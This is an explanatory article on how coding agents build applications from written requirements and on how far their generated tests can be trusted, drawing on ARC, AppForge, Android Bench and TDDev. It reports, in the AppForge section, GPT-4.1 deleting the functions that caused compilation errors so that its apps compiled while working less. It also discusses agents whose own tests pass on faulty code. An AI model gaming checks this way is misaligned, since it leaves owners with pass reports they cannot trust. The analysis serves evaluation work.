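# Software built by AI agents from text and screenshots, and the generated tests used to check it

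## From a written requirement to a tested program

A coding agent is software that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write and change other software. A person describes the program they want in words, sometimes adding screenshots or sketches of its pages. The agent plans the work, writes the files, runs them and changes them when something breaks. It can also write tests, which are small programs that run the main one and check the results. The person may end up with a working application and a report that every test passed, without having read the code or the tests. Judging how far to trust that report requires a few ideas from software testing, most of them much older than coding agents.

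### What a coding agent does

A language model by itself answers a request for code once, and nothing checks whether the code runs. In *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) list four things an agent adds to the model: planning, which breaks a large job into smaller ones; memory, which keeps earlier work and outside information available; tools, such as a compiler or a search engine; and reflection, in which the model checks and corrects its own output. They name Claude Code and Cursor as typical products.

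In practice, much depends on feedback. The agent runs the program, and the model reads the error or test result before writing the next version. A *repair loop* is a version of this cycle in which the agent runs the tests, reads the failures and changes the code, up to a fixed number of rounds. Dong and colleagues describe the developer's role as shifting from writing the code to setting the task, supervising the process and reviewing the result.

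### Requirement, interface, test and code

A *requirement* is a description, in words or pictures, of what a program must do or how it must look. For example, an online shop might have the rule "orders over 50 euros ship free" and charge 5 euros for shipping on all other orders.

Before anyone can write code for the rule, someone has to decide where it belongs in the program. An *interface* is the agreed boundary between two parts of a program, which specifies what one part passes in, what comes back, and under what name. For the shop, the interface could be a function named `shipping_cost` that takes the order total in euros and returns the shipping charge in euros. The programmer of the checkout page, or the author of a test, can then write code that calls the function by its right name before anyone has decided how it works inside.

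The code behind the interface is short:

```
def shipping_cost(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

A test calls this function with a known input and compares the answer with the right one. Bender, in *Testing Overview*, a chapter on how Google tests its software, gives a minimal case in which a calculator subtracts 5 from 2 and the test compares the result with −3. The *assertion* is the line that makes the comparison. For the shop, a correct test can be a single assertion:

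```
assert shipping_cost(50) == 5
```

An order of exactly 50 euros is not over 50 euros, so the customer pays. If the function returns anything other than 5, the test fails.

Tests can come before or after the code. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basic course text of an international body that certifies software testers, describes *test-driven development*, in which programmers write the tests first, then write code to satisfy them, then tidy up both. It also describes the related *behaviour-driven development*, in which people write the tests in simple sentences that a customer can follow, usually in the form Given/When/Then. A test for the shop might read, "Given a basket worth 60 euros, when the customer opens the checkout, then shipping is free." A tool should then translate the sentence into a test that a computer can run.

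Coding agents can follow the same order for a whole application. In *Compiling Large Multi-Modal Requirement Documents into Runnable Software Systems*, Kong, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system that derives interfaces from each requirement, generates tests for every interface before it writes any application code, and records which interfaces, tests and code belong to which requirement. In this order, whoever writes the tests has to work from the requirement because there is no code yet to copy an answer from, but the tests can still be wrong.

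A *generated test* is a test written by a language model. A *reference test* is one that people wrote or checked, and that a study uses as its standard of correctness. A program's *pass rate* is the share of tests it passes. This figure means little unless the reader knows which kind of test was used, because an agent's program could pass all of the agent's own tests but only half of the reference tests.

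### Three levels of test

Tests also differ in how much of the program they check. A *unit test* checks one part alone, as the assertion about `shipping_cost(50)` does. An *integration test* checks several parts together. An *end-to-end test* checks the whole program by operating it as a user would.

The shop example shows why one level of testing is not enough. Suppose the basket keeps its totals in cents and passes them to `shipping_cost`, which works in euros. A basket worth 12 euros is treated as 1,200 euros, so the customer gets free shipping. The basket and the shipping function both pass their unit tests because each works correctly on its own. Only a test that runs the two together can reveal the error. Bender makes the general point that unit tests cannot verify a contract between components developed by different teams.

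An end-to-end test of the same rule would start the shop, open it in a browser, put goods in the basket, go to the checkout and read the shipping line on the page. A person can script these steps in advance, or a *browser tester* can carry them out. A browser tester is a language model that operates the web application in a browser and reports whether a feature works. Either way, the test treats everything between the click and the page as a "black box" (Bender, 2016, *What Makes a Good End-to-End Test?*). The same article warns that end-to-end tests are slower, harder to maintain and more "flaky" than smaller ones, meaning they sometimes fail when nothing is wrong with the program. As a very rough guide, Google aims for about 80% unit tests, 15% integration tests and 5% end-to-end tests.

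That mix suits engineers who know their system and want quick answers. It's less clear that it suits someone who has just received an unfamiliar application from an agent and wants to know whether the shop works.

### Missed faults and false alarms

Now consider a second test of the shipping rule:

```
assert shipping_cost(60) == 0
```

The expected value is right, since an order of 60 euros does ship free. But if the programmer had typed `total >= 50` instead of `total > 50`, an order of exactly 50 euros would also ship free. Both programs return the same result at 60 euros, so the faulty one would pass the test. A "pass" verdict on a faulty program is a *missed fault*. The standard testing glossary's term is "false-negative result", in the entry reproduced on imbus' *false negative result* page.

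Testers have long known that such faults are more likely at the boundaries between groups of inputs. They divide the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike. Here one group runs up to 50 euros and the other starts just above it. One input from the middle of a group is usually enough to test the rest of that group, but ISTQB teaches testers to also try the values on either side of each boundary. For a shop that counts in cents, those are 50.00 and 50.01.

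The program with `>=` is a *mutant*, a copy of a program with one small deliberate fault. A test *kills* a mutant if the test fails when run on it. Because the people who make a mutant know it has a fault, they can check whether a test detects it. The test at 50 euros kills the `>=` mutant, but the test at 60 euros does not. Another mutant has `return 5` where the right program has `return 0`, so nobody ever gets free shipping. The test at 60 euros kills this mutant, and the test at 50 euros does not.

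Then there is a test that is simply wrong:

```
assert shipping_cost(50) == 0
```

This test wrongly treats "over 50" as "50 or more", so it fails a correct program, which charges 5 euros for a 50-euro order. A "fail" verdict on a correct program is called a *false alarm*. A false alarm can occur even when the assertion is correct, for example when a page loads slowly during an end-to-end test.

| Program | Test: 50 euros pays 5 | Test: 60 euros ships free | Wrong test: 50 euros ships free |
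|---|---|---|---|
| Free above 50 (right) | pass | pass | fail (false alarm) |
| Free at 50 or more (mutant) | fail | pass (missed fault) | pass (missed fault) |
| Never free (mutant) | pass (missed fault) | fail | fail |

The wrong test does damage in both directions. It fails the right program and passes the mutant that has the same misreading in it. (It also fails the program that never ships free, which deserves to fail, though for a different reason.)

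The two good tests together tell these three programs apart, but a program that gives free shipping only when the total is exactly 60 euros passes both of them. ISTQB has a similar example, in which a programmer writes "x = 10" where the rule is "x ≤ 10". Tests at 10 and 11 both pass, but a test at 9 finds the fault. When a program has unlimited possible inputs, no finite list of them can rule out every fault of this kind, which is why the syllabus teaches that testing can show the presence of defects but cannot prove their absence.

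Code coverage, the percentage of lines that a set of tests executes, doesn't help much either. Tests at 20 and 60 euros together run every line of `shipping_cost`, but the `>=` mutant passes both. Bender makes the same complaint that coverage records only whether a line ran, not whether the result was right.

### The oracle problem

To write the expected answer in each assertion so far, 5 or 0, somebody had to know what the shop should charge. A *test oracle* supplies that knowledge through a procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of finding such a procedure. A computer can produce a million order totals in a moment, but it cannot tell from the totals alone which are correct. In the standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues point out that researchers had spent nearly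 four decades on generating test inputs automatically, with many advances, but had given much less attention to how to check the outputs.

Barr and colleagues define two properties of an oracle by comparing it with an imaginary "ground truth" that always gives the right answer. D(a) means that the oracle accepts behaviour a, and G(a) means that a is correct. The oracle is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a), so that it never accepts wrong behaviour. It is *complete* if G(a) implies D(a), so that it never rejects right behaviour. An incomplete oracle will raise false alarms. A fault can be missed either because the oracle is unsound or because no test tries an input that reveals it. The test at 60 euros is sound, since free shipping at 60 euros is correct even in the faulty program, but it misses the fault because it never tries 50. The wrong test tries 50 but is unsound, because it accepts free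 shipping there. Adding more inputs would fix the 60-euro test but not the wrong one.

The survey by Barr and colleagues sorts the sources of right answers into a few families. A formal specification, written in a mathematical language, can settle every case, but few projects have one. Some failures can be recognized without a specification. A checkout that crashes is broken, whatever the shipping rule is. Testers can also use something that already exists, such as an earlier version of the program, its documentation, or a known relation between results. In the shop, adding an article to the basket should never turn free shipping into paid shipping. Checking that relation exposes the program that ships free only at exactly 60 euros, and nobody has to know the right charge for any particular order. It doesn't expose the `>=` mutant, which satisfies the relation. When none of these sources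 is available, a person has to judge the result, and according to the survey, much of the research tries to reduce the time this takes.

For programs that start from a written description, the obvious oracle is the description. Often it isn't enough. Barr and colleagues call such documents "often partial and ambiguous", and Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, give an exact test for when the ambiguity matters. A requirement is ambiguous for the purpose of writing code if it has two plausible readings I and I′, and there is some input x for which the expected outputs differ:

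F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x)

Here F_I(x) is what the program should return for x under reading I. One of their examples is an instruction to return items "filtered by" a threshold, which one programmer could read as keeping the items above it and another as keeping those below.

Under this definition, the shipping rule may be ambiguous. Taken literally, "over 50 euros" excludes 50, but plenty of shopkeepers would say "over 50" and be surprised to learn that a customer with a 50-euro basket had paid for shipping. If "50 or more" is a plausible reading, the two readings differ at x = 50, the same input that makes the best test. The labels in the table then depend on what the owner meant. If she meant "50 or more", the test that looked wrong is right, and it correctly fails the `>` program.

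The requirement also leaves open whether a 55-euro basket ships free when a 10% discount brings it down to 49.50 euros, because its author didn't think of discounts. Yang and colleagues call this kind of ambiguity vagueness, meaning that a requirement leaves out necessary details. Screenshots can leave the same gaps. One that shows a checkout total of 72 euros with the word "free" beside it settles the page layout and one case of the rule, but a total of 72 euros is no more informative about the boundary than one of 60.

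A person who noticed the gap could ask the shop owner. A language model that writes a test without asking has to choose the number after the `==` from its own reading of the requirement. The oracle problem remains, because the model's reading now determines what counts as correct. If the same model also wrote the code, and read "over 50" as "50 or more" both times, the test will pass whatever the owner meant.

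### Guiding repair and giving evidence

While an agent is building a program, a failed test guides repair by showing that something needs changing and roughly where. Once the program is finished, people want tests to provide evidence about it. ISTQB similarly distinguishes between using tests to find defects, which somebody then removes, and using them to measure quality directly, for decisions such as whether to release.

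A mediocre test can still guide repair. If the agent forgot about free shipping, failing the test at 60 euros will lead it to add the rule, which improves the program. Even a wrong test may do no harm if the agent rechecks the requirement and discards the test. But if the agent trusts the wrong test, it changes `>` to `>=`, the test passes and the repair loop ends. The false alarm has then made a correct program wrong, while the final report shows every test passing.

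The agent kept changing the program until the tests passed or it ran out of rounds, so a final pass partly reflects when the loop stopped. How much that pass should raise confidence in the program depends on how often wrong programs would also have passed. For example, passing the test with a 60-euro order rules out a program that never ships free, but it can't show whether the program ships free for orders "over 50" or "50 or more", because both versions would pass. Tests that the agent never saw during repair are better evidence because it couldn't adjust the code to pass them, but their expected answers must also be correct.

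For most of the history of programming, people could also check a program by reading its code. At Google, another engineer reviews every change before it goes in. Reading the code becomes impractical when agents write it faster than anyone can read it, and many of the people who now ask for programs could not judge the code anyway. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) assume that most users of AI-written code cannot reliably verify it. They did not measure this, but they cite research in which business professionals struggled to find flaws in AI-written analyses even when the flaws took no programming knowledge to see. Anyone can try a program by hand, but Bender argues that this does not scale to a large product with many features.

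Somebody also has to check the tests. Bender, at Google, says that people should read them, because "there are no tests for the tests themselves", and that engineers should keep each test simple enough to be obviously right. When an agent writes the tests along with the code, people would have more tests to read.

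## How well ARC's programs worked and where its tests fell short

In ARC, Kong and colleagues' system, agents derive interfaces and tests from each requirement before writing any application code. Because the agents write the code to pass these tests, passing them doesn't prove that the finished programs work. So Kong and colleagues had people write a second set of tests independently of ARC, and ran those on the finished programs.

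### Six web systems

The programs were partial copies of six well-known websites: BookStack (a wiki), Keep (Google's note-taking app), Stack Overflow (questions and answers for programmers), PrestaShop (an online shop), 12306 (the Chinese railway's ticket site) and Ctrip (travel booking). Six graduate students with computer science backgrounds wrote the requirement documents. They spent a week exploring the sites and another week writing, about 200 hours in all, and revised the documents after group reviews. The documents range from 32 requirements for BookStack to 152 for Ctrip.

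Each system has between 30 and 80 end-to-end reference tests, each covering one specific scenario, such as booking a ticket. A test passes only if it can carry out every action and each one produces the expected result. A booking test that reaches the last page still fails if the price there is wrong.

ARC ran on Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, and built each system three times. Kong and colleagues compared it with four other tools that generate programs from descriptions: MetaGPT, in which several agents play different roles in a software company; OpenHands, an open-source coding agent; and the commercial tools Cursor and Copilot. The table gives the average percentage of reference tests passed.

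| Web system | Tests | ARC | MetaGPT | OpenHands | Cursor | Copilot | ARC's lead over the best rival (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookStack | 30 | 91.1 | 76.7 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 52.2 | 14.4 |
| Keep | 45 | 91.9 | 55.6 | 40.0 | 40.7 | 69.6 | 22.2 |
| Stack Overflow | 60 | 86.7 | 53.3 | 37.2 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| PrestaShop | 75 | 85.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 | 68.0 | 34.7 | 17.8 |
| 12306 | 80 | 78.8 | 41.3 | 31.7 | 50.8 | 45.0 | 27.9 |
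| Ctrip | 80 | 75.4 | 18.8 | 15.0 | 36.3 | 23.8 | 39.2 |

ARC passed a larger share of tests than the best rival on each system, by about 26 percentage points on average. Kong and colleagues also report the average relative gain, as 50.6% in their abstract and 50.4% in their results. Percentage points are the safer measure because a rival's low score makes the relative gain look larger. On Ctrip, for example, ARC's relative gain is 108% because Cursor, the best rival, passed only 36% of the tests.

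All the tools did worse on the larger systems. ARC's score was about 16 points lower on Ctrip than on BookStack, and MetaGPT's was 58 points lower. Kong and colleagues attribute the rivals' results to lost detail and unfinished work. For example, MetaGPT works from a summary of the document, and some of the tools left placeholder data in place of a working database. The researchers also found that new features broke old ones.

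The absolute scores may be too high for all five systems, because the sites are famous and a language model has probably read a good deal about them in training. Kong and colleagues reply that familiarity can't be enough, since the rivals often failed half the tests. That's a fair defence of the comparison, but it doesn't show how ARC would score on a program that nobody has built before.

### What the generated tests contributed

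To find out which parts of ARC mattered, Kong and colleagues removed them one at a time. The first variant generated no tests. The second took the requirements in arbitrary order. Full ARC uses an ordered traversal, in which a broad requirement contains narrower ones, and the agents design the broad requirement's interfaces, build the narrower ones, and then write the broad one's own code. The third kept no traceability record, which lists the interfaces, tests and code that belong to each requirement. The figures are again percentages of the people's tests.

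| Web system | Full ARC | No generated tests | No ordered traversal | No traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookStack | 91.1 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Keep | 91.9 | 60.0 | 75.6 | 86.7 |
| Stack Overflow | 86.7 | 56.7 | 35.0 | 83.3 |
| PrestaShop | 85.8 | 38.7 | 53.3 | 74.7 |
| 12306 | 78.8 | 67.5 | 36.3 | 77.5 |
| Ctrip | 75.4 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 71.3 |

Removing the generated tests lowers ARC's pass rate by 11 to 47 points, and removing the ordered traversal lowers it by 16 to 52. Removing the traceability record lowers it by 1 to 5 points on five of the systems and by 11 on PrestaShop.

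The small differences deserve little weight. Full ARC's figures are averages over three runs, but the reduced variants seem to have been run only once, since each of their figures corresponds to a whole number of tests (27 of 30 for BookStack without traceability, for instance) and none has a standard deviation. One BookStack test is worth 3.3 points, so a fall of 1.1 could easily be chance. A fall of 30 or 40 points is much harder to explain by chance.

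On at least two systems, BookStack and Keep, the generated tests seem to have helped ARC beyond making it use the model more. Removing the tests also removes the repair loop, so the variant without them might have done worse only because it did less work. But it used nearly as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) as full ARC, with 11.7 million against 11.8 million on BookStack and 16.7 million against 17.5 million on Keep. Its pass rate on the tests written by people was still over 30 points lower on both systems.

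They also account for much of ARC's lead. Without its tests, ARC does worse than the best rival on BookStack, Keep and PrestaShop.

There is good evidence that ARC's generated tests guide repair well, but the removal experiment provides little evidence about whether passing those tests reliably shows that a feature works.

ARC needed between 2.4 hours (BookStack) and 6.1 hours (Ctrip) per system, and between 12 and 27 million tokens. Its rivals finished within an hour. MetaGPT used about 0.8 million tokens on average, and OpenHands, which used the most among the rivals, 8.7 million. The rivals did little more work on longer documents, which Kong and colleagues see as part of the reason they did badly on the large systems. Because the tools used such different amounts of time and tokens, the main comparison shows what each one produces when left alone, but not what OpenHands would do with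 six hours and a good set of tests.

### Two-thirds of the tests, a third of the apps

Six websites are a small sample, so Kong and colleagues also ran ARC on AppForge, a benchmark of 101 Android apps. Every app ARC produced compiled, meaning its code could be turned into something a phone can install. The apps passed 68.3% of their test cases on average, more than those built by any system ARC was compared with, but only 31.2% of the apps passed all of their tests.

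The tasks in *AppForge* (Ran, Cao and colleagues, 2025) come from real open-source apps. An agent operated each app and recorded every tap and the resulting screen, and a language model turned the recordings into test scripts and a written task. Five experienced Android developers then checked the tasks and tests over several rounds until they agreed. The tests are therefore reference tests, though a model drafted them.

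Ran and colleagues define the two scores as follows. If app *i* has *tᵢ* tests and passes *pᵢ* of them, the test pass rate over *N* apps is

(1/N) × Σ pᵢ/tᵢ

while the whole-suite rate, which they call functional success, is the share of apps for which pᵢ = tᵢ. Suppose there are ten apps with ten tests each, and 70 of the 100 tests pass. If three apps fail everything and seven are perfect, the whole-suite rate is 70%. If every app fails three tests, it is zero. The test pass rate is the same in both cases, so it can't show how many finished apps there are.

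ARC's results lie between these extremes. The perfect apps contribute 31.2 points to the average. The other 68.8% of apps contribute the remaining 37.1 points, so they pass about 54% of their tests on average (37.1 / 68.8).

(The definition by Ran and colleagues averages only over apps that compile, but their own results don't fit it. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting compiled 46 apps at the first attempt, and 15 of those passed everything. That alone would put the average at 33% or more, yet they report 21.9%. They seem to have counted apps that failed to compile as zero. For ARC it makes no difference, because all of its apps compiled.)

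GPT-5 had the best result in the original 2025 experiment, passing 29.1% of the tests and completing 18.8% of the apps after a chance to fix compilation errors. ARC's test pass rate is 39 percentage points higher, and the share of its apps that pass every test is 12 points higher. Some of that gain must come from using a newer model. Most of the additional passing tests were in apps that still failed other tests.

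Compiling is a weak check on a program, and an agent that repairs code to pass a weak check can make the program worse. When Ran and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 its compilation errors and let it try again, the share of its apps that compiled rose from 7% to 74%, but its test pass rate fell from 2.4% to 1.9%. The model had deleted the functions that caused the errors, and the average app shrank from 367 lines of code to 58.

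Even the whole-suite rate may overstate how well the apps work. Each AppForge assertion checks only whether an element is present on or absent from the screen. When Ran and colleagues fed random input to the apps that had passed every test, about half of them crashed. The task descriptions given to ARC also set out the reference tests in words, including what to tap and what should then appear, yet ARC still failed at least one test on more than two-thirds of the apps.

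The same gap shows up with models much newer than the one ARC used. Android Bench 2.0 is a set of 30 long Android tasks, most of them changes to existing apps, for which Google reports two numbers. A run counts towards the pass rate only if it gets a perfect score. The completion rate gives partial credit for working functions, undamaged old features, followed instructions and correct appearance, with penalties for things like code that doesn't build. Google's *Leaderboard Archive* has these results for 11 November 2026:

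| Model | Pass rate (%) | Completion rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 40.0 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.3 | 85.6 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 28.0 | 82.2 |

Opus has a higher average completion rate but finishes slightly fewer tasks, although with 30 tasks the difference in pass rates is well within the margin of error. On one task, a change to the internal structure of a file manager, both Claude models averaged 95% completion but passed none of their five runs.

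The missing parts in such cases can be minor or serious. Google describes a run that scored 90% even though rotating the phone erased whatever the user had typed, and another that scored 88% even though a video kept playing in the background after it had scrolled off the screen. A run that scored 95% had only a visual stutter. Neither measure separates these faults well, because the pass rate treats the stutter the same as a program that never ran, and the completion rate makes lost input look minor. Someone who wants to use the app soon should probably look at the pass rate first and then check what failed.

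For the six web systems, Kong and colleagues report only the share of tests passed, not the share of runs that passed every test. The average BookStack run failed nearly 3 of its 30 tests, and the average Ctrip run failed about 20 of 80, so the share of runs with no failures would probably be near zero for these systems.

ARC was also tested on incomplete versions of the AppForge requirements, with the same model and method. Its programs passed 68.0% of tests and 31.7% of whole suites when it had the full documents (slightly different from the main results), but only 41.8% and 18.3% when it had the incomplete ones. An agent can fill some gaps by guessing what such an app usually does, but evidently not enough to make up for the missing requirements.

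### Students write the requirements

Because so much depends on the document, it matters who can write one. Kong and colleagues recruited 21 undergraduates from a software engineering course, in seven groups of three. All of them knew some web development and had used AI coding tools for at least six months, so they were beginners only in a loose sense. After a warm-up task, each group described five features of the 12306 site, such as login and ticket booking, and had ARC build them. The first version of the paper gives results by group, listed here in order of the number of requirements.

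| Group | Requirements | Writing time (hours) | Generation time (hours) | Reference tests passed (%) | Preferred method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 80 | ARC |
| 7 | 58 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 86 | ARC |
| 1 | 70 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 90 | ARC |
| 2 | 120 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 90 | ARC |
| 5 | 134 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 96 | ARC |
| 6 | 144 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 94 | unstructured prompting |
| 3 | 174 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 96 | ARC |

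The pass rate rises almost steadily with the number of requirements. Seven groups are too few to prove much, and a careful group might write documents that are both longer and better. Still, the pattern fits the AppForge result, and Kong and colleagues observed that groups with vague or incomplete documents were more likely to have missing behaviour.

The average of 90.3% isn't comparable to the 78.8% that ARC reached on 12306 in the main evaluation. The students covered only five features, and they could revise their requirements after seeing what ARC had built, which they did about five times on average. Revising this way is arguably closer to how people would use such a system. No group built the same features with another tool, so the preferences in the last column are based on the students' earlier experience.

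The group that preferred ordinary prompting had a good result, 94%, but complained about the hours of waiting and the difficulty of working out which requirement, test or piece of code had caused unexpected behavior. Some students compared earlier versions of the program by hand.

### A rule that nobody wrote down

Kong and colleagues examined the reference tests that ARC's programs failed and found two main causes. An example of the first comes from the part of 12306 where customers save passengers' details. ARC's program checked for empty fields and badly formatted entries but not for duplicates, which the requirement document hadn't mentioned. A customer could therefore register the same passport twice.

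A rule missing from the document will also be missing from the code and from ARC's tests, since both come from that document. Better test-writing technique would not reliably fix this. An agent could enter the same passport twice, but it could not tell from the document whether the site should accept or refuse the second entry. This is the oracle problem again, and the feature would probably pass all its generated tests and still behave wrongly. The tests written by people caught the error because someone expected behavior that the document didn't specify.

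When Google's reviewers prepared Android Bench 2.0, they treated a test as faulty if it expected behaviour the instructions never asked for. By that standard, the failed duplicate check is a false alarm and the program did nothing wrong. The standard is sensible for comparing how faithfully different models follow instructions, but a railway that ordered a ticket site would not be satisfied to learn that its document was at fault. Kong and colleagues count the case as a limitation of ARC and conclude that documents have to be clear and explicit, which requires the person writing them to think of the duplicate passport in advance.

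The second cause showed up in PrestaShop's "Recently Viewed" list, which should display the products a customer has just looked at. The requirement was in the document, and ARC had a test for it. The test failed with a message that the viewed product was not shown. That could happen because the product page never recorded the visit, the database lost it, or the list had the right data but failed to display it. ARC tried repairs until it used up its fixed number of rounds, then kept the last version and moved on to the next requirement.

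The "Recently Viewed" test was still failing when ARC stopped, so a report of the final test results would alert the program's owner to the problem, and a programmer could take over from there. Nothing in ARC's own results would alert the owner to the duplicate passports. More repair rounds or more informative error messages might well fix the first kind of failure, but they would not help with the second.

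Kong and colleagues also acknowledge that ARC's tests concentrate on common paths through the program and a few prominent edge cases, so faults can survive even where the document is complete. ARC may also overlook security and speed, which its tests were not designed to cover. Later experiments directly measured how well agents can write tests from a complete requirement.

Kong and colleagues do not report how often code passed ARC's own tests but failed the human-written reference tests, which is the number that would help most in judging ARC's tests. On Ctrip, the code passed 75.4% of the reference tests. Nearly all of the failures may have been in features where ARC had run out of rounds with its own tests still failing. In that case, a pass from ARC would be quite trustworthy, and the owner would know which features to check. But if most of the failures were in features that had passed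 all of ARC's tests, its passes would be poor evidence that the code works. The pass rate is compatible with either explanation. Kong and colleagues could probably calculate the missing number by matching the reference tests to ARC's records of whether the code for each requirement passed its generated tests.

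## TDDev: testing web applications in a browser while they are built

ARC's agents set the names of a program's interfaces before they write its tests, so a test can call each part directly. *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Wan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes TDDev, a system that tests a web application through the pages, buttons and fields a customer sees, rather than calling its parts by name. It states each test in ordinary words, and a browser tester carries it out on the application the coding agent has built. An earlier version, described in *Automatically Generating Web Applications from Requirements Via Multi-Agent Test-Driven Development* (Wan, Liang and colleagues, 2025), also accepted pictures of the intended design.

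Coding agents usually check their work in a terminal, the text window where programs print results and error messages. This works for a function such as `shipping_cost`, because a failed assertion prints a message there, but it works badly for a web application, which runs partly on a server and partly in the user's browser. When a customer presses "Place order", code in the browser has to detect the click and send a request, the server has to record the order, and the page has to show a confirmation. If the agent did not connect the button to any code, the server still starts normally and the terminal shows no error, because no request arrives.

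A script can press the button in a real browser, but it has to identify the button first. One run of a coding agent may produce a "Place order" button and the next a "Buy now" link on a different page, so a script written for the first application would fail on the second. In practice, as Wan and colleagues point out, people test the application by hand, figure out what is wrong and explain it to the agent.

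### Tests in words, carried out in a browser

TDDev starts from a short request such as "a shopping website". A language model first describes specific people who might use the site and what each wants to do there. For a food distribution site, these might be a coordinator with food to post and a recipient looking for offers nearby. The idea comes from *soap opera testing*, in which testers act out realistic or exaggerated stories about users. Wan and colleagues adopted it because a model that simply lists requirements tends to produce many versions of the most obvious one.

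The model then turns each goal into a test with a feature, an ordered list of steps, and an outcome that should appear on the page. For the free-shipping rule, the steps could be adding 60 euros' worth of goods to the basket and opening the checkout, and the outcome would be a shipping charge of zero. The user can read and correct these tests before the agent writes any code.

In the second stage, TDDev starts the application and opens it through Playwright, a tool that lets a program control a browser. The browser tester reads the page's *accessibility tree*, a text outline of headings, fields and buttons that browsers also supply to screen readers. The model uses this outline, the test and a record of earlier actions to either write Playwright code for the next action or give a verdict of pass, fail or partial. TDDev runs the code, adds the result to the record and asks the model again.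 The same test can work with a "Place order" button or a "Buy now" link because the model chooses each action based on the current page. If the tester runs out of steps before reaching a verdict, TDDev records a fail, even if the application has no fault.

The third stage turns a failed test into a report for the coding agent. In one example, the tester opened a login page and filled in the email and password but found no button to submit them. The report lists the feature, the steps the tester completed, the step that failed and what the tester saw, which is more useful than "login doesn't work". But the report is based entirely on the tester's own record and explanation, so if the tester misread the page, it describes a fault that doesn't exist.

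### Three repair schedules

Wan and colleagues ran these stages on three schedules, which differ in how much control the system keeps over the coding agent.

On the *incremental* schedule, the agent builds one feature at a time. After each one, TDDev runs the new feature's test and reruns every test that passed earlier to catch *regressions*, which are features that worked before a change and fail after it. The new feature counts as finished only if all the tests pass in the same run. Otherwise the agent gets a report and tries again, up to five times, and then TDDev moves on to the next feature.

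On the *whole-project* schedule, the agent builds the entire application first. TDDev then runs all the tests, and the agent repairs everything it can. This cycle repeats until every test passes, up to five times.

On the *agent-controlled* schedule, the agent receives tools for starting the application and running the tests, and advice on how to use them. It decides when to test and when to stop.

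The incremental schedule can use far more tokens than the whole-project schedule. With six features and five attempts at each, the agent may need 30 repair sessions for one application, and every session runs more tests than the last. In one set of runs, the incremental schedule used 108.7 million tokens, while the whole-project schedule used 4.5 million with the same model.

### WebGen-Bench

Wan and colleagues scored the finished programs mainly on *WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for websites that agents write from scratch. It has 647 tests and 101 requests of about 500 characters each, written to sound like a customer with no technical knowledge. GPT-4o drafted the tests, and two doctoral students independently corrected them and settled their differences by discussion. Each test gives an action to take on the site and the expected result. These are reference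 tests, since people checked them, but a browser tester still has to carry them out and judge the result.

That tester answers yes, partial or no, and the score gives half credit for a partial:

Accuracy = (N_yes + 0.5 × N_partial) / N_total × 100%

For example, a site with six yes, two partial and two no verdicts scores 70%. A site where every feature partly works scores 50%, the same as a site where half the features work fully and the rest don't work at all.

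Scores have risen quickly. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 27.8%, the highest of the general-purpose models that Lu and colleagues tried. By October 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer and cheaper model, had scored 61.7% in tests reported in *TeleGen* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). That score counts only first attempts, before any repair, and gives no half credit for partial results.

### How often the tester is wrong

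Wan and colleagues checked two parts of TDDev separately before relying on them. To check the test writer, they compared its tests with the human-written ones in WebGen-Bench. On ten applications, the generated tests covered 57 of the 62 human-written tests (92%). The generated suites were twice as long, and the tests they missed were mainly for things like site-wide navigation links.

A human test counts as covered if some generated test addresses the same feature. The generated test could still expect the wrong result, or use an input that reveals nothing, like the 60-euro order. Good coverage is also fairly easy to get on WebGen-Bench, because its makers ensured that each test corresponds to something in the request. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind ARC) includes rules that the request leaves unstated, such as that two people can't book the same meeting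 room for overlapping times. None of the ten models tested covered more than 66% of the human checklist, or more than 54% of these unstated rules.

To evaluate the browser tester, Wan and colleagues prepared 20 working applications and 20 with a known bug, each with one test. The tester correctly failed all 20 broken applications but also failed 5 of the 20 working ones.

Three of the five false alarms came from the tester's own Playwright code. In one, the test step was to click a calculator's "add" button, which was marked "+". The tester looked for an element with the text "Add", found none and stopped. In the other two cases, the tester applied the test too strictly. It rejected one registration form because the confirmation message was worded slightly differently from the one in the test. A person would have passed the calculator and probably the form.

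Zero missed faults in 20 is encouraging, but the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. The task was also easier than real testing, since each broken application had a single test for its one known bug. WebTestBench is closer to what a customer would face. Its 100 applications came from Lovable, a commercial service that builds websites from descriptions, and people recorded which items on each checklist failed. Even when Kong, Zhang and colleagues gave the models these human checklists, GPT-5.1 found only 63.4% of the real defects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported defects more cautiously, yet 39% of its reports were wrong. Slow-loading pages caused some of the false alarms. Many faults were missed because the tester passed features without clear evidence either way.

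(The 39% is a share of fail verdicts, while TDDev's 5 in 20 is a share of correct programs, so the two aren't directly comparable.)

Several groups have asked people to repeat a browser tester's work, and most found that the people agreed with the tester on 80% to 95% of the tests. Lu and colleagues report 86% to 94%, depending on which model built the sites. In *TeleGen*, people who didn't know the tester's verdicts agreed with 54 of 60. *WebUIProof* (2026) reports roughly 80% or more on 100 samples, with higher agreement when the tester is allowed more steps.

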